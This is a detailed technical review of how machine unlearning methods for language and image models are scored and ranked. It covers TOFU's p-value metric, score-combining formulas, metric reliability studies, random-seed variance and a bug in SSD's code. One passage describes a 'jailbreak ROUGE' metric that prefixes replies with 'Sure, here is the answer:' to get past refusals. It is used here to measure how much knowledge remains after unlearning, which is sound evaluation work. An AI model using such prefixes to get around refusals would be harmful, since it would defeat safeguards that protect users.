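A developer who wants to remove a hazardous capability doesn't much care whether an attacker can tell that the model once had the knowledge, so a ranking that leaves out privacy metrics could be right for that goal. Leaving them out is also normal practice. For example, *TULIP* (2026) evaluates the removal of hazardous knowledge by accuracy on the WMDP questions and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

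In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) compare methods on WMDP at roughly equal utility instead of using a combined score. They pick a version of each method that gets about 35% on MMLU, down from 45% for the original model, and compare accuracy on the hazardous questions. On biology, the original model gets 53% and the eight methods range from 36% to 41%. Matching utility avoids having to decide how much forgetting a point of utility is worth, but the comparison holds only at that level of utility.

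This defence doesn't fully justify GradDiff's first place on TOFU. TOFU tests deletion, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well GradDiff would remove knowledge of a subject such as virology. GradDiff also lost about a fifth of the original model's utility. A developer might well prefer AltPO, which forgot less but kept 95% of that utility.

An author who drops privacy therefore needs to say which goal the ranking serves. GradDiff's result could accurately be described as "best at suppressing the forget set while keeping utility", but "best at unlearning" would be inaccurate if readers take unlearning to mean deletion.

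### A competition with a different formula

Dorna and colleagues say they follow the ranking procedure of a 2025 competition, but they changed the formula. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the original procedure. Teams had to make language models forget synthetic stories, synthetic biographies containing personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. The organisers received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. They ran the submitted code themselves on private data, because a team with access to that data could have retrained a model on the retain set.

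The final score has three parts:

- The task aggregate is the harmonic mean of 12 scores, which cover word-for-word completion and question answering on the forget and retain sets of all three tasks.
- The privacy score is 1 - 2 × |AUC - 0.5|. AUC is the probability that an attack rates a text from the training data as more likely to be training data than an unseen text. At 0.5 the attacker is guessing and the score is 1.
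- Utility is accuracy on MMLU.

The organisers then take the arithmetic mean of the three, but Dorna and colleagues use a harmonic mean at this step too. With the competition's arithmetic mean, GradDiff would have come second in their comparison instead of last.

The competition's own results are sensitive to the same choice. The table shows the top five teams on the larger, seven-billion-parameter model. The last column was calculated for this report from the published scores.

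| Team | Task aggregate | Privacy | MMLU | Final score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 |

Under a harmonic mean, AILS-NTUA would still win, but ZJUKLAB would drop from second to fourth of these five teams, and Mr. Snuffleupagus would rise from fourth to second.

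Removing the privacy score also changes the winner. ZJUKLAB beats AILS-NTUA on both the task aggregate and MMLU, so it would finish ahead under any sensible way of combining those two. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that privacy attacks and scores based on text overlap are not enough to judge unlearning. That may be right, but the team had an obvious interest in saying so because it did badly on the privacy attack.

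A utility floor decided first place. The organisers admitted only models that kept at least 75% of the original model's MMLU accuracy, which set the threshold at 0.371. The team SHA256 had a final score of 0.711, slightly above the 0.706 of the winner, AILS-NTUA, but the organisers disqualified it because its MMLU accuracy was 0.275. Ramakrishna and colleagues explain that the floor is meant to exclude trivial solutions that ruin the model but still score well on the other two parts. The final score needs some such protection because it is an arithmetic mean. With a harmonic mean, SHA256 would have scored 0.52 and lost to AILS-NTUA even without a floor.

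### A p-value used as a score

TOFU's own measure of forgetting, forget quality, is harder to combine with other scores because it is a p-value. The evaluator first computes a truth ratio for each question in the forget set. Maini and colleagues originally defined this as the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, with an adjustment for length. The ratio is low when the model retains the answer.

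The evaluator does this for the unlearned model and for the retrained reference, which gives two sets of ratios. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of each set that is at or below x, for every value x. The largest difference between the two shares, D, measures the gap between the sets. D is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The last step turns D into a p-value, and here the number of questions comes in. When both models answer the same n questions, the formula in Maini and colleagues' appendix reduces to

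p = 2 × exp(-n × D²),

with a maximum of 1. Suppose D is 0.1. With 400 questions p is 0.04, so the unlearned model fails at the usual 5% threshold. With 200 questions p is 0.27, and it passes. With 40 questions p is 1, a perfect score. The gap between the models is the same each time.

Koh and colleagues' results show the effect on real models. They report forget quality as -log10(p), so lower is better and values below 1.3 pass. The table shows their results for a one-billion-parameter model before any unlearning. The last two columns were calculated for this report using the formula above.

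| Forget set | Questions | -log10(p) before unlearning | Implied gap D | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 authors | 400 | 20.8 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 10 authors | 200 | 12.2 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 2 authors | 40 | 2.9 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The untouched model looks far closer to passing on the smallest forget set, although its gap from the reference is largest there. A method needs to close less than a third of the gap to pass on the smallest set, but nearly three-quarters to pass on the largest. The p-values for the two larger models Koh and colleagues tested follow the same pattern.

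All eight methods in their comparison pass with two authors to forget, seven pass with ten, and two pass with 20. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the smaller task being easier, which may be part of the reason, but the test is also much weaker with 40 questions. Methods can still fail it, as none of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried got past 0.05 on the two-author set, even after ten epochs.

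Within a single forget set, converting to a p-value doesn't change how the methods rank, because every method is tested on the same number of questions and a larger gap always means a lower p. Averaging over forget sets can distort the ranking. Koh and colleagues test SCE, a variant of gradient ascent that acts only on named entities. On the one-billion-parameter model, it scores 7.97, 0.41 and 0.04 for forget sets of 20, 10 and 2 authors. It ties for first on the smallest set and comes third on the middle one, but its average of 2.80 is the worst of the eight methods, and almost all of that average comes from the largest set.

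Forget quality has some strengths. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio over raw probability because two reference models trained with different seeds could assign different probabilities to the same answer. When they compared reference models trained on slightly different retain sets, the p-values on forget data were all above 0.75, as they should be. But they warn that a model producing gibberish can score well, because it assigns about equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. They rely on model utility to catch such cases.

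A high p-value also means only that the test found no clear difference, not that the models match. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, compared the p-value with two direct measures of the distance between distributions. It found that the p-value sometimes failed to reflect real differences, and replaced it with one of those measures, Jensen-Shannon distance. D would be another simple replacement, since it doesn't shrink or grow merely because the forget set has more questions.

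Even then, the evaluator would have to decide which correct answer to use. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, applied gradient ascent to TOFU's two-author forget set. With TOFU's reworded answers, the logarithm of forget quality improved from -20.73 before unlearning to -5.03 after it. With the original answers, it was -31.05 after unlearning, and the model could still recite answers from the forget set word for word. These figures are too extreme for a test on 40 questions, where even two sets of ratios with no overlap would give about -23, so they should not be compared with those of Koh and colleagues, but the gap between the two wordings is still large.

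### A formula that rewards doing nothing

Koh and colleagues combine forget quality with utility by multiplying -log10(p) by the percentage of utility lost. Lower values are better for both, so they look for the smallest product. They argue that multiplication penalises a method that does badly on either measure.

It does so only if the other number is not close to zero. The original model has lost no utility, so its product is 0, the same as the retrained reference's, however much of the forget set it retains. When choosing settings, Koh and colleagues discard versions whose -log10(p) exceeds 12. This rule would exclude the original model on the two larger forget sets but not on the smallest, where its -log10(p) is at most 2.9.

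This affects one ranking, for the seven-billion-parameter model with two authors to forget. SCN, a variant of gradient ascent that acts only on nouns, has the lowest product. Its -log10(p) is 2.896, the same as before unlearning, and its privacy measure is also unchanged. Its utility rose by 0.28%, which makes the product negative, at -0.81. By this formula, a method with no measurable forgetting ranks above seven others, including six that pass the forget-quality test.

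Koh and colleagues notice a similar case on the largest forget set, where SCE gets the lowest product because its utility rose slightly, and point out that its forget quality is far from passing. The paper prints the two components beside the product, so readers can check both cases. From the product alone, they could not tell a method that forgets cleanly from one that barely changes the model.

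## Tests of whether the metrics themselves can be trusted

If a test showed that nine of twelve metrics were bad, researchers would lose most of their ways to change how unlearning methods rank by choosing different metrics. Three research groups have run such tests, and their results agree on a few metrics but conflict on many others.

### Faithfulness and robustness

Dorna and colleagues require a metric to be faithful, giving higher scores to models that learned the facts than to models that did not. They also require it to be robust, so that its assessment of an unlearned model still holds after later changes that should not affect it.

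To measure faithfulness, they trained 60 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Thirty of them, pool P, learned the facts about the 20 forget-set authors from the original answers, from reworded answers or from long biographies. The other 30, pool N, never saw those facts. Some of these trained on the retain set alone, and others also trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities. This variety makes it harder for a metric to do well by picking up on the format of the training text. For a metric m,

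faithfulness = AUC(m(P), m(N)).

This is the share of the 900 possible pairs, one model from each pool, in which the model that learned the facts scores higher. Guessing would give 0.5.

For robustness, they took about 400 models unlearned by eight methods and changed them in two ways. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, here 4 bits, to save memory. It teaches the model nothing, so a metric of remaining knowledge should not rise. Relearning trains the model on the forget set for one epoch. Scores should rise then, but no faster than those of a retrained reference given the same training. If m is the score before the change, m′ the score after it, and Δ the difference m′ - m, the two measures are

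Q = min(m / m′, 1) for quantization, and

R = min(Δ of the reference / Δ of the unlearned model, 1) for relearning.

A score that doubles after quantization gives Q = 0.5. (The paper prints the ratio in Q inverted, but in its plots and explanation a rise in the score lowers Q.) If relearning adds 0.4 to the unlearned model's score and 0.2 to the reference's, R is also 0.5. Robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

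| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Attack: ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
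| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Attack: Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Attack: LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Attack: Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

ROUGE measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The jailbreak version starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" to get past refusals. The four attacks are the membership inference attacks used to compute the privacy score.

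Extraction strength ranks first overall. The truth ratio is the most faithful metric, but it does badly after relearning. Three of the four attacks are nearly as faithful but do worst under quantization, and Dorna and colleagues warn against relying on them alone.

Small differences in the faithfulness column mean little. An AUC of 0.92 from two groups of 30 has a standard error of about 0.04 by a common approximation, so the test cannot reliably distinguish 0.92 from 0.95.

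Extraction strength also did best in an earlier test that defined robustness differently. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, compared five metrics by how well scores before an attack correlated with scores after it. Extraction strength had the highest correlation under relearning and under attempts to read the answer from the model's middle layers. They note that a weak correlation could be caused by the unlearning methods rather than the metric, and that it is hard to tell which.

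### How one word can distort extraction strength

Extraction strength is 1 minus the share of the correct answer that the model must see before it completes the rest exactly. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) defines it equivalently as the length of the longest correctly predicted ending divided by the length of the answer.

If a model predicts 19 words of a 20-word answer correctly, exact memorisation, the share of words predicted correctly, is 0.95 wherever the mistake falls. Extraction strength is 0.95 if the mistake is the first word, 0.50 if it is the tenth, and 0 if it is the last.

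Both high and low scores can mislead. A model that goes wrong at the first word may never give the answer to someone who asks the question, yet it scores almost as high as one that recites the answer. This makes the score useful for finding hidden knowledge, but less useful for predicting what users will see. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, object that a model can recite everything except the last word and still score the same as one that gets nothing right. They conclude that a low score does not guarantee that the model has forgotten.

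Yüce and colleagues' own results include an example of this. FUNDIAL reduced extraction strength on the forget set from 0.706 to 0.047, and their own method, ATWU, reduced it to 0.035. A language model also graded answers to reworded questions, counting the most revealing answer to each. On that measure, ATWU cut the original model's score by 84% and FUNDIAL cut it by 41%. The team had tuned both methods on extraction strength, which would tend to narrow the gap on that metric.

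The same metric name can also refer to different quantities. *EvoMU* (2026) uses "extraction strength" for the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer under prompts designed to extract it, so its figures are not comparable with these.

### A metric that looks inside the model

All 12 metrics in the first test use the model's outputs. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes a metric called the unlearning depth score, which uses the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The score requires the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference.

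1. Run the original model on a question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the key words, such as a name or a date.
2. At one layer, replace the original model's activations with those of the reference at the positions that predict those words. The log-probability drops by some amount, D1, because the reference lacks the knowledge.
3. Do the same with activations from the unlearned model, and call the drop D2.
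4. Divide D2 by D1, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for every layer where D1 exceeds 0.05, and average the results, giving more weight to layers with a larger D1.

A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference. For one TOFU answer, "historical fiction", D1 at layer 13 was 1.299 and D2 was 0.299, so D2/D1 was 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21, so most of the knowledge was still recoverable. The logit lens, a simpler technique that decodes each layer's activations directly, gave 0.80 for the same example. Lee, Kim and Jo think the scores differ because unlearning shifted the activations into a form that the logit lens could not decode.

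They tested 20 metrics on 150 unlearned models: the original 12, their own, three others that use activations or gradients, and versions of the four attacks rescaled against the reference. Their metric scored highest at 0.951, followed by the logit lens at 0.902 and extraction strength at 0.875. Extraction strength was the best of the metrics that need only model outputs.

The inventors of the winning metric ran this test, and they also changed its robustness formulas. They had a reason. Quantization can damage a model's writing so that ROUGE falls whatever the model knows, and the original formula gives full marks for any fall. Theirs penalises changes in both directions:

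Q = 1 - |m′ - m| / (m′ + m),

with a matching formula for relearning. The new formulas cannot explain their metric's lead on faithfulness, 0.971 against 0.947 for the truth ratio, since robustness plays no part in it. The metric does have a blind spot, which they acknowledge. Because they limit the ratio to 1, over-unlearning looks the same as perfect unlearning.

### Where the three tests agree

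The two text-model tests have 12 metrics in common. Their rankings of these metrics agree closely on faithfulness (Kendall's tau of 0.86) but much less on robustness (0.27) and overall (0.32). Extraction strength ranks first of the 12 in both tests. Between the tests, the truth ratio drops from third to ninth, and paraphrased ROUGE falls from 0.72 to 0.21, the lowest score of the 12.

The scores for membership inference attacks change in the opposite direction. The quantization score of Min-K rises from 0.48 to 0.92, so the finding that these metrics are fragile under quantization did not hold up. The new formula explains only part of the rise, because applying it to the same scores could raise an average of 0.48 to 0.65 at most. The rest must come from the models or the set-up. Dorna and colleagues quantized only models unlearned at a low learning rate, where quantization has the most effect.

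The third test, by Chen and colleagues, covers 13 metrics on a model that handles both images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first with 0.950, and ROUGE came second with 0.921. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between the unlearned model and the reference was the most faithful metric, at 0.991. Fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.63 and 0.60 for faithfulness, not far above guessing. The test did not include extraction strength.

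Seven metrics appear in all three tests. These are their overall scores.

| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Attack: ZLib | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Attack: Min-K | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Attack: LOSS | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Attack: Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

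ROUGE is the best of the seven metrics in one test and the worst in another. Tau is 0.52 between the first and third columns, 0.05 between the first and second, and -0.24 between the second and third. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the benchmarks, since a metric could suit short answers about pictures better than long answers about authors. Even then, a good result on one benchmark would be weak grounds for using the metric on another.

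### Forking paths in the tests

Each test involved choices much like those in a comparison of unlearning methods, such as which robustness formula to use. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of ratio as the first test but apply it to a score for forgetting instead of one for remaining knowledge. The table shows the quantization score that each formula gives for the same change.

| Remaining-knowledge score | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo | Chen and colleagues |
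|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Falls from 0.10 to 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the forgetting score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, which looks like a small change. This may help explain why 11 of the 13 metrics in that test score at least 0.90 under quantization.

Another choice is which models to test. Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, because nobody would deploy them. They report that without this filter, robustness to quantization would have been lower still. For each metric, they also excluded models that did not qualify as unlearned by that metric, so two metrics' robustness scores can come from different sets of models.

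Choosing the interventions also took judgement. The first test dropped probing, which decodes a middle layer, after nearly every metric scored 0.99 or 1. It also uses jailbreak prompts to build a metric, whereas Wang and colleagues use them as an attack that a metric should withstand. Both decisions are reasonable, and the paper explains them.

Then there is the harmonic mean. Recalculating the first test's overall scores from its published columns gives these orders.

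| Way of combining | Top four metrics | Truth ratio's place |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Extraction strength, exact memorisation, truth ratio, paraphrased probability | 3rd |
| Arithmetic means throughout | Extraction strength, exact memorisation, truth ratio, paraphrased ROUGE | 3rd |
| One harmonic mean of the three columns | Extraction strength, exact memorisation, paraphrased probability, probability | 7th |
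| Lowest of the three columns | Extraction strength, then paraphrased probability and probability (tied), exact memorisation | 11th |

Extraction strength ranks first every time, so its position is much more convincing than those below it. The lower positions matter because Dorna and colleagues put the top four metrics into the memorisation score they use to rank methods. Combining the columns differently would have changed which metrics went into that score.

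Using these two criteria is itself a choice. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) also judges metrics by whether they are practical, and objects to any that needs a retrained reference model, since a developer who had one would not need unlearning. The unlearning depth score does not meet this criterion, although a version that skips the reference ranks the 150 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.994).

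### What is left to choose

Few metrics perform badly enough in enough tests to be ruled out everywhere. The clearest failure is a measure of similarity between two models' internal representations, which scored 0.05 in the activation-patching study, but it is not a standard choice. For text models, there is a good case for making extraction strength the default measure of memorisation and supplementing it with reworded questions. An author who used something else would then have to explain why.

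Tests of individual metrics cannot settle which method ranks first. The two rankings in *OpenUnlearning* differ in whether they count privacy, and such tests cannot show whether privacy should count. The pools of models used to test faithfulness also contain no over-unlearned models, so a metric can pass that test while rewarding over-unlearning.

The privacy score guards against this, but it relies on the four attacks that proved fragile in the first test. Dropping them would leave only memorisation and utility, the combination under which GradDiff ranked first. The evidence for dropping them is also weak, because the ranking uses versions of the attacks rescaled against the reference. These scored between 0.69 and 0.79 in the activation-patching study, close to exact memorisation at 0.78.

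Researchers do not always act on the results of their own metric tests. Lee, Kim and Jo keep the truth ratio in their memorisation score although it ranked 16th of the 20 metrics they tested. Chen and colleagues rank unlearning methods without BLEU, the top metric in their tests, but include fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice accuracy.

Adding a better metric can change a ranking, though perhaps not by much. Lee, Kim and Jo ranked eight methods with and without the unlearning depth score in the privacy component. NPO and SimNPO, initially only 0.02 apart, swapped second and third place, and the other six kept their ranks.

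## Random seeds

A gap as small as the one between NPO and SimNPO can also close or reverse when an evaluator repeats the experiment with different seeds. The training seed determines the original model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and the unlearning seed determines random details of the unlearning run, such as the order of the forget set examples.

Evaluators often train one model, run each method on it several times, and report the average and spread of the scores. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues criticise this practice in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (first released October 2025, since revised). A method's score can depend heavily on which trained model it starts from, and repeated runs from one model cannot reveal this.

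### Many runs from one model

Suppose an evaluator trains I models, runs a method J times on each, and averages all the scores. Let T be the variance between trained models and U the variance between runs on the same model. The variance of the average is then

(T + U / J) / I.

Repeating the unlearning method on each model shrinks only the U term, while training more models shrinks both U and T. With only one trained model, T stays at its full size no matter how many times the evaluator reruns the method.

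UNSIR, a method for image classifiers, trains the model on noise designed to damage its recognition of the forget class and then repairs it with retain data. In Lanyon and colleagues' main image experiments, UNSIR's accuracy on the forget class had a T of about 38.6 and a U of about 22.9, in squared percentage points. The formula gives these standard errors.

| Trained models | Runs on each | Standard error, in points |
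|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 |

The evaluator in the second row would also be overconfident. With ten runs from one model, they could estimate only U, so the standard error would appear to be √(22.9 / 10), or 1.5 points, which is less than a quarter of the true figure.

Published tables contain spreads of this kind. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) used UNSIR to remove the class "rocket" from a classifier and report an accuracy of 28.66% ± 4.98 on that class afterward. The original model's accuracy was 80.90% ± 0.00, which suggests that every run started from the same trained model. A spread of 4.98 corresponds to a variance of 24.8, which is close to Lanyon and colleagues' U, with nothing added for T.

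A developer who wants to know how well a method works on a particular trained model can test it on that model alone, but a published ranking needs results from more than one, because its readers will apply the methods to other models.

The formula describes one method's average score, not the difference between two methods' averages. If all methods start from the same ten trained models, a model that is hard to unlearn may worsen every method's score, and subtracting one score from another cancels some of that effect. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for such comparisons, therefore gives every method the same seeds.

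### How much the scores vary

Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with 75 training seeds. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and CIFAR-20, which groups the same photographs into 20 broader classes. They ran each method with ten unlearning seeds on every trained model, for a total of 750 runs per method for each forgotten class.

The table shows their results for forgetting a narrow category within a broader class, such as rockets within vehicles, averaged over five categories. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set. Random Labels trains it on random wrong labels for the forget set. SSD shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole, and LFSSD is a version of SSD that needs no labels. The last column shows how many trained models, and how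 many runs on each, are needed to measure forget accuracy to within one point with 95% confidence.

| Method | Forget accuracy: T | Forget accuracy: U | Retain accuracy: T | Retain accuracy: U | Models × runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSIR | 32.2 | 27.7 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 160 × 3 |
| Bad Teacher | 7.6 | 12.0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 43 × 4 |
| Random Labels | 7.2 | 43.4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 56 × 5 |
| SSD, original code | 6.2 | 0.7 | 22.7 | 1.2 | 27 × 1 |
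| SSD, corrected code | 295.1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | 1,134 × 1 |
| LFSSD, original code | 0.07 | 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.25 | 1 × 1 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | 43.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 168 × 1 |

The unlearning seed sometimes adds more noise than the training seed. For Random Labels, the variance in forget accuracy is six times as large between runs on one model as between models. Even so, one run on each of ten models gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.4 for ten runs on one model. The variances also differ greatly between categories. UNSIR's T is 32.2, with a standard deviation of 27.0 across the five categories.

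Retain accuracy varies far less than forget accuracy for the first three methods, so five trained models with two runs each would be enough to measure UNSIR's retain accuracy to the same precision. A comparison with only a few seeds may therefore rank such methods reliably on utility but poorly on forgetting.

Lanyon and colleagues found a similar pattern when trying to remove the influence of malicious participants from a model that learns from simulated clicks how to order search results. Ten runs from one trained model showed much less spread than single runs from ten models.

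Their language-model test was smaller, with five training seeds and one unlearning seed for each, on TOFU's two-author forget set. Gradient ascent's scores covered nearly the whole possible range on both utility and forget quality. The spread in forget quality is less concerning than the spread in utility, because forget quality is a p-value from 40 questions and changes sharply with modest changes in the gap D. By the formula given earlier, widening D from 0.15 to 0.30 lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.05. A training seed on TOFU changes only the fine-tuning, so these results leave out variation from pretraining.

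Andreou and colleagues, from the same research group, report some even larger spreads. They used unlearning to remove the influence of a random 0.1% of a set of celebrity photographs, about 18 images, from a ResNet-18 classifier. With Random Labels, accuracy on those images was on average 48.9 points below the retrained reference's, with a standard deviation of 34.0 points over ten seeds. Each seed changed the starting weights, the data order, the choice of images to forget and the unlearning run together, so we cannot tell from this result which mattered most. With only about 18 images, classifying one more or one fewer correctly changes accuracy by about 5.6 points.

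Noise can also build up during unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with four seeds. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then widened steadily. A method that runs longer may therefore need more seeds.

Reporting has been slow to change. Andreou and colleagues compared three earlier frameworks for image unlearning and found that only one, Deep Unlearn, supported several seeds. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which introduces a method for language models that generate text by filling in masked words, reports results from three unlearning seeds. The results varied little, and the paper concludes that the method's behaviour is not an artefact of a single seed. This is good evidence that the results are stable between unlearning runs,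 but it does not show whether they would hold with a different training seed.

### Splitting a computing budget

Training a new model usually takes longer than unlearning, so an evaluator with limited computing time has to decide how many runs to make on each one. The organisers of the 2023 unlearning competition faced a similar decision when they sampled models for scoring. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

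J = √((cost of training a model / cost of one run) × (U / T)).

Lanyon and colleagues recommend numbers of runs that match this rule, rounded up. In their image experiments, training took roughly 1,000 seconds, and one UNSIR run with its evaluation took about 200. With UNSIR's variances of 38.6 and 22.9, J is 1.7, which rounds up to two runs per model.

In 12,000 seconds, an evaluator could train ten models with one run each, for a standard error of 2.5 points. Eight models with two runs each would take slightly less time and give the same precision. A single model would leave time for 55 runs, but the standard error would be 6.2 points. The exact value of J therefore matters little here, as long as the evaluator trains several models. If training took 100 times as long as a run, the rule would give eight runs per model.

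Using one run per model also lets the evaluator calculate a valid standard error without estimating T and U separately, because the spread of the scores includes both kinds of noise. High precision still requires a lot of computing. The 160 models and 480 runs in UNSIR's row of the table would take about three days for one method and one category.

### A fault in the code for SSD

A method with no random steps gives the same result every time from the same trained model. Foster and colleagues describe SSD as deterministic and report its spread as 0.00. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) omits the spread for LFSSD. But a spread of zero between runs does not measure how results would differ with another trained model. Lanyon and colleagues also found that the published code was not fully deterministic.

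SSD rates the importance of each weight by its gradients, which measure how much the error on each example would change if the weight changed. The correct calculation squares each example's gradient and then averages the squares. The code instead averages the gradients within a batch before squaring, so positive and negative gradients can cancel.

Suppose four examples have gradients of 3, -3, 1 and -1. The correct importance is the mean of their squares, (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5. If the code batches 3 with -3 and 1 with -1, both batch averages are zero and so is the importance. If it batches 3 with 1 and -3 with -1, the batch averages are 2 and -2 and the importance is 4. The result is biased, and it depends on how the unlearning seed shuffles the examples.

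Lanyon and colleagues wrote corrected versions that process examples individually. The variance between unlearning runs fell to exactly zero, and retain accuracy became much steadier across training seeds, with T falling from 22.7 to 0.61 for SSD. They describe the corrected versions as more stable, but their table shows that forget accuracy varied more across trained models. Its standard deviation rose from 2.5 points to 17.2 for SSD and from 0.3 to 6.6 for LFSSD.

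The settings may explain the corrected versions' high variance. Lanyon and colleagues kept the selection threshold from the original code and say that the corrected versions still need proper tuning. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found the same shortcut in popular software for training models on a series of tasks. On a simple benchmark, the batched calculation reached almost the same best accuracy as the exact one, but needed a setting orders of magnitude larger. A threshold chosen for the faulty SSD could therefore be wrong for the corrected one, which might then forget the category in some trained models but not in others. Until someone retunes the corrected versions, their high variance is weak evidence against SSD as a method.

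### Reporting the best seed

Noise favours a particular method only when someone selects among the results. The best of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. UNSIR's total standard deviation in the main experiments is √(38.6 + 22.9), or 7.8 points, so the best of five seeds would exceed its true average by about nine points.

Suppose a new method and its rival are equally good and both are as noisy as UNSIR. If the author reports the new method's best result from five trained models and the rival's average, the new method will appear nine points ahead. With ten trained models, the lead would be 12 points. Choosing the best of five unlearning runs on a single trained model would give a lead of 5.6 points.

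Reporting the best of five seeds for every method still favors the noisier ones. With the variances in the table above, UNSIR would gain about 9.0 points on forget accuracy and Bad Teacher about 5.1. If the two were equally good on average, UNSIR would appear to lead by nearly four points because its results vary more between seeds.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that reporting the best of ten seeds raised the AUC of ordinary tabular classifiers by an average of 0.045 across 2,047 datasets, with increases on 92% of them. The effect disappeared once datasets reached about 5,000 rows, because larger samples leave less noise to exploit. Roth leaves open whether the results apply to images and text, but many unlearning tests have far fewer than 5,000 examples, such as TOFU's 40-question test.

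Selection can also happen without any author hiding a result. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tried 10,000 seeds on an image classifier and found that the best and worst accuracy differed by about two percentage points. It points out that major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and that reviewers are more likely to accept those with impressive scores. Even if each author runs one seed and reports the result honestly, the published results can come from luckier seeds than average.

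*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) generally recommends reporting the whole distribution of results, but argues that researchers who want to compare the best possible models should tune the seed like any other setting. In unlearning, tuning works for the unlearning seed, since a developer can run a method ten times and deploy the best result if the score used to choose it is available in practice. It doesn't work for the training seed, because a developer who receives a deletion request already has a trained model.

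### Nothing to rank

Even a careful comparison of unlearning methods may not produce a reliable ranking. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) tested four methods on ten tabular datasets, using ten training seeds and one unlearning seed for each. The methods were gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set, NegGrad+, which combines the first two, and SCRUB, which trains a copy to agree with the original model on the retain set and disagree on the forget set. Cosma and Finke both also worked on the training-seeds paper.

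They compared the methods on four measures:

- M2 measures how closely the unlearned model's internal representations of forget-set records match the retrained reference's, relative to the typical match for retain-set records. Zero is ideal.
- M4 measures whether forget-set records sit unusually close to their nearest neighbours in the retain set, inside the unlearned model. The ideal is 0.50.
- Attack accuracy is the success rate of a membership inference attack, ideally 0.50.
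- Retain accuracy measures utility.

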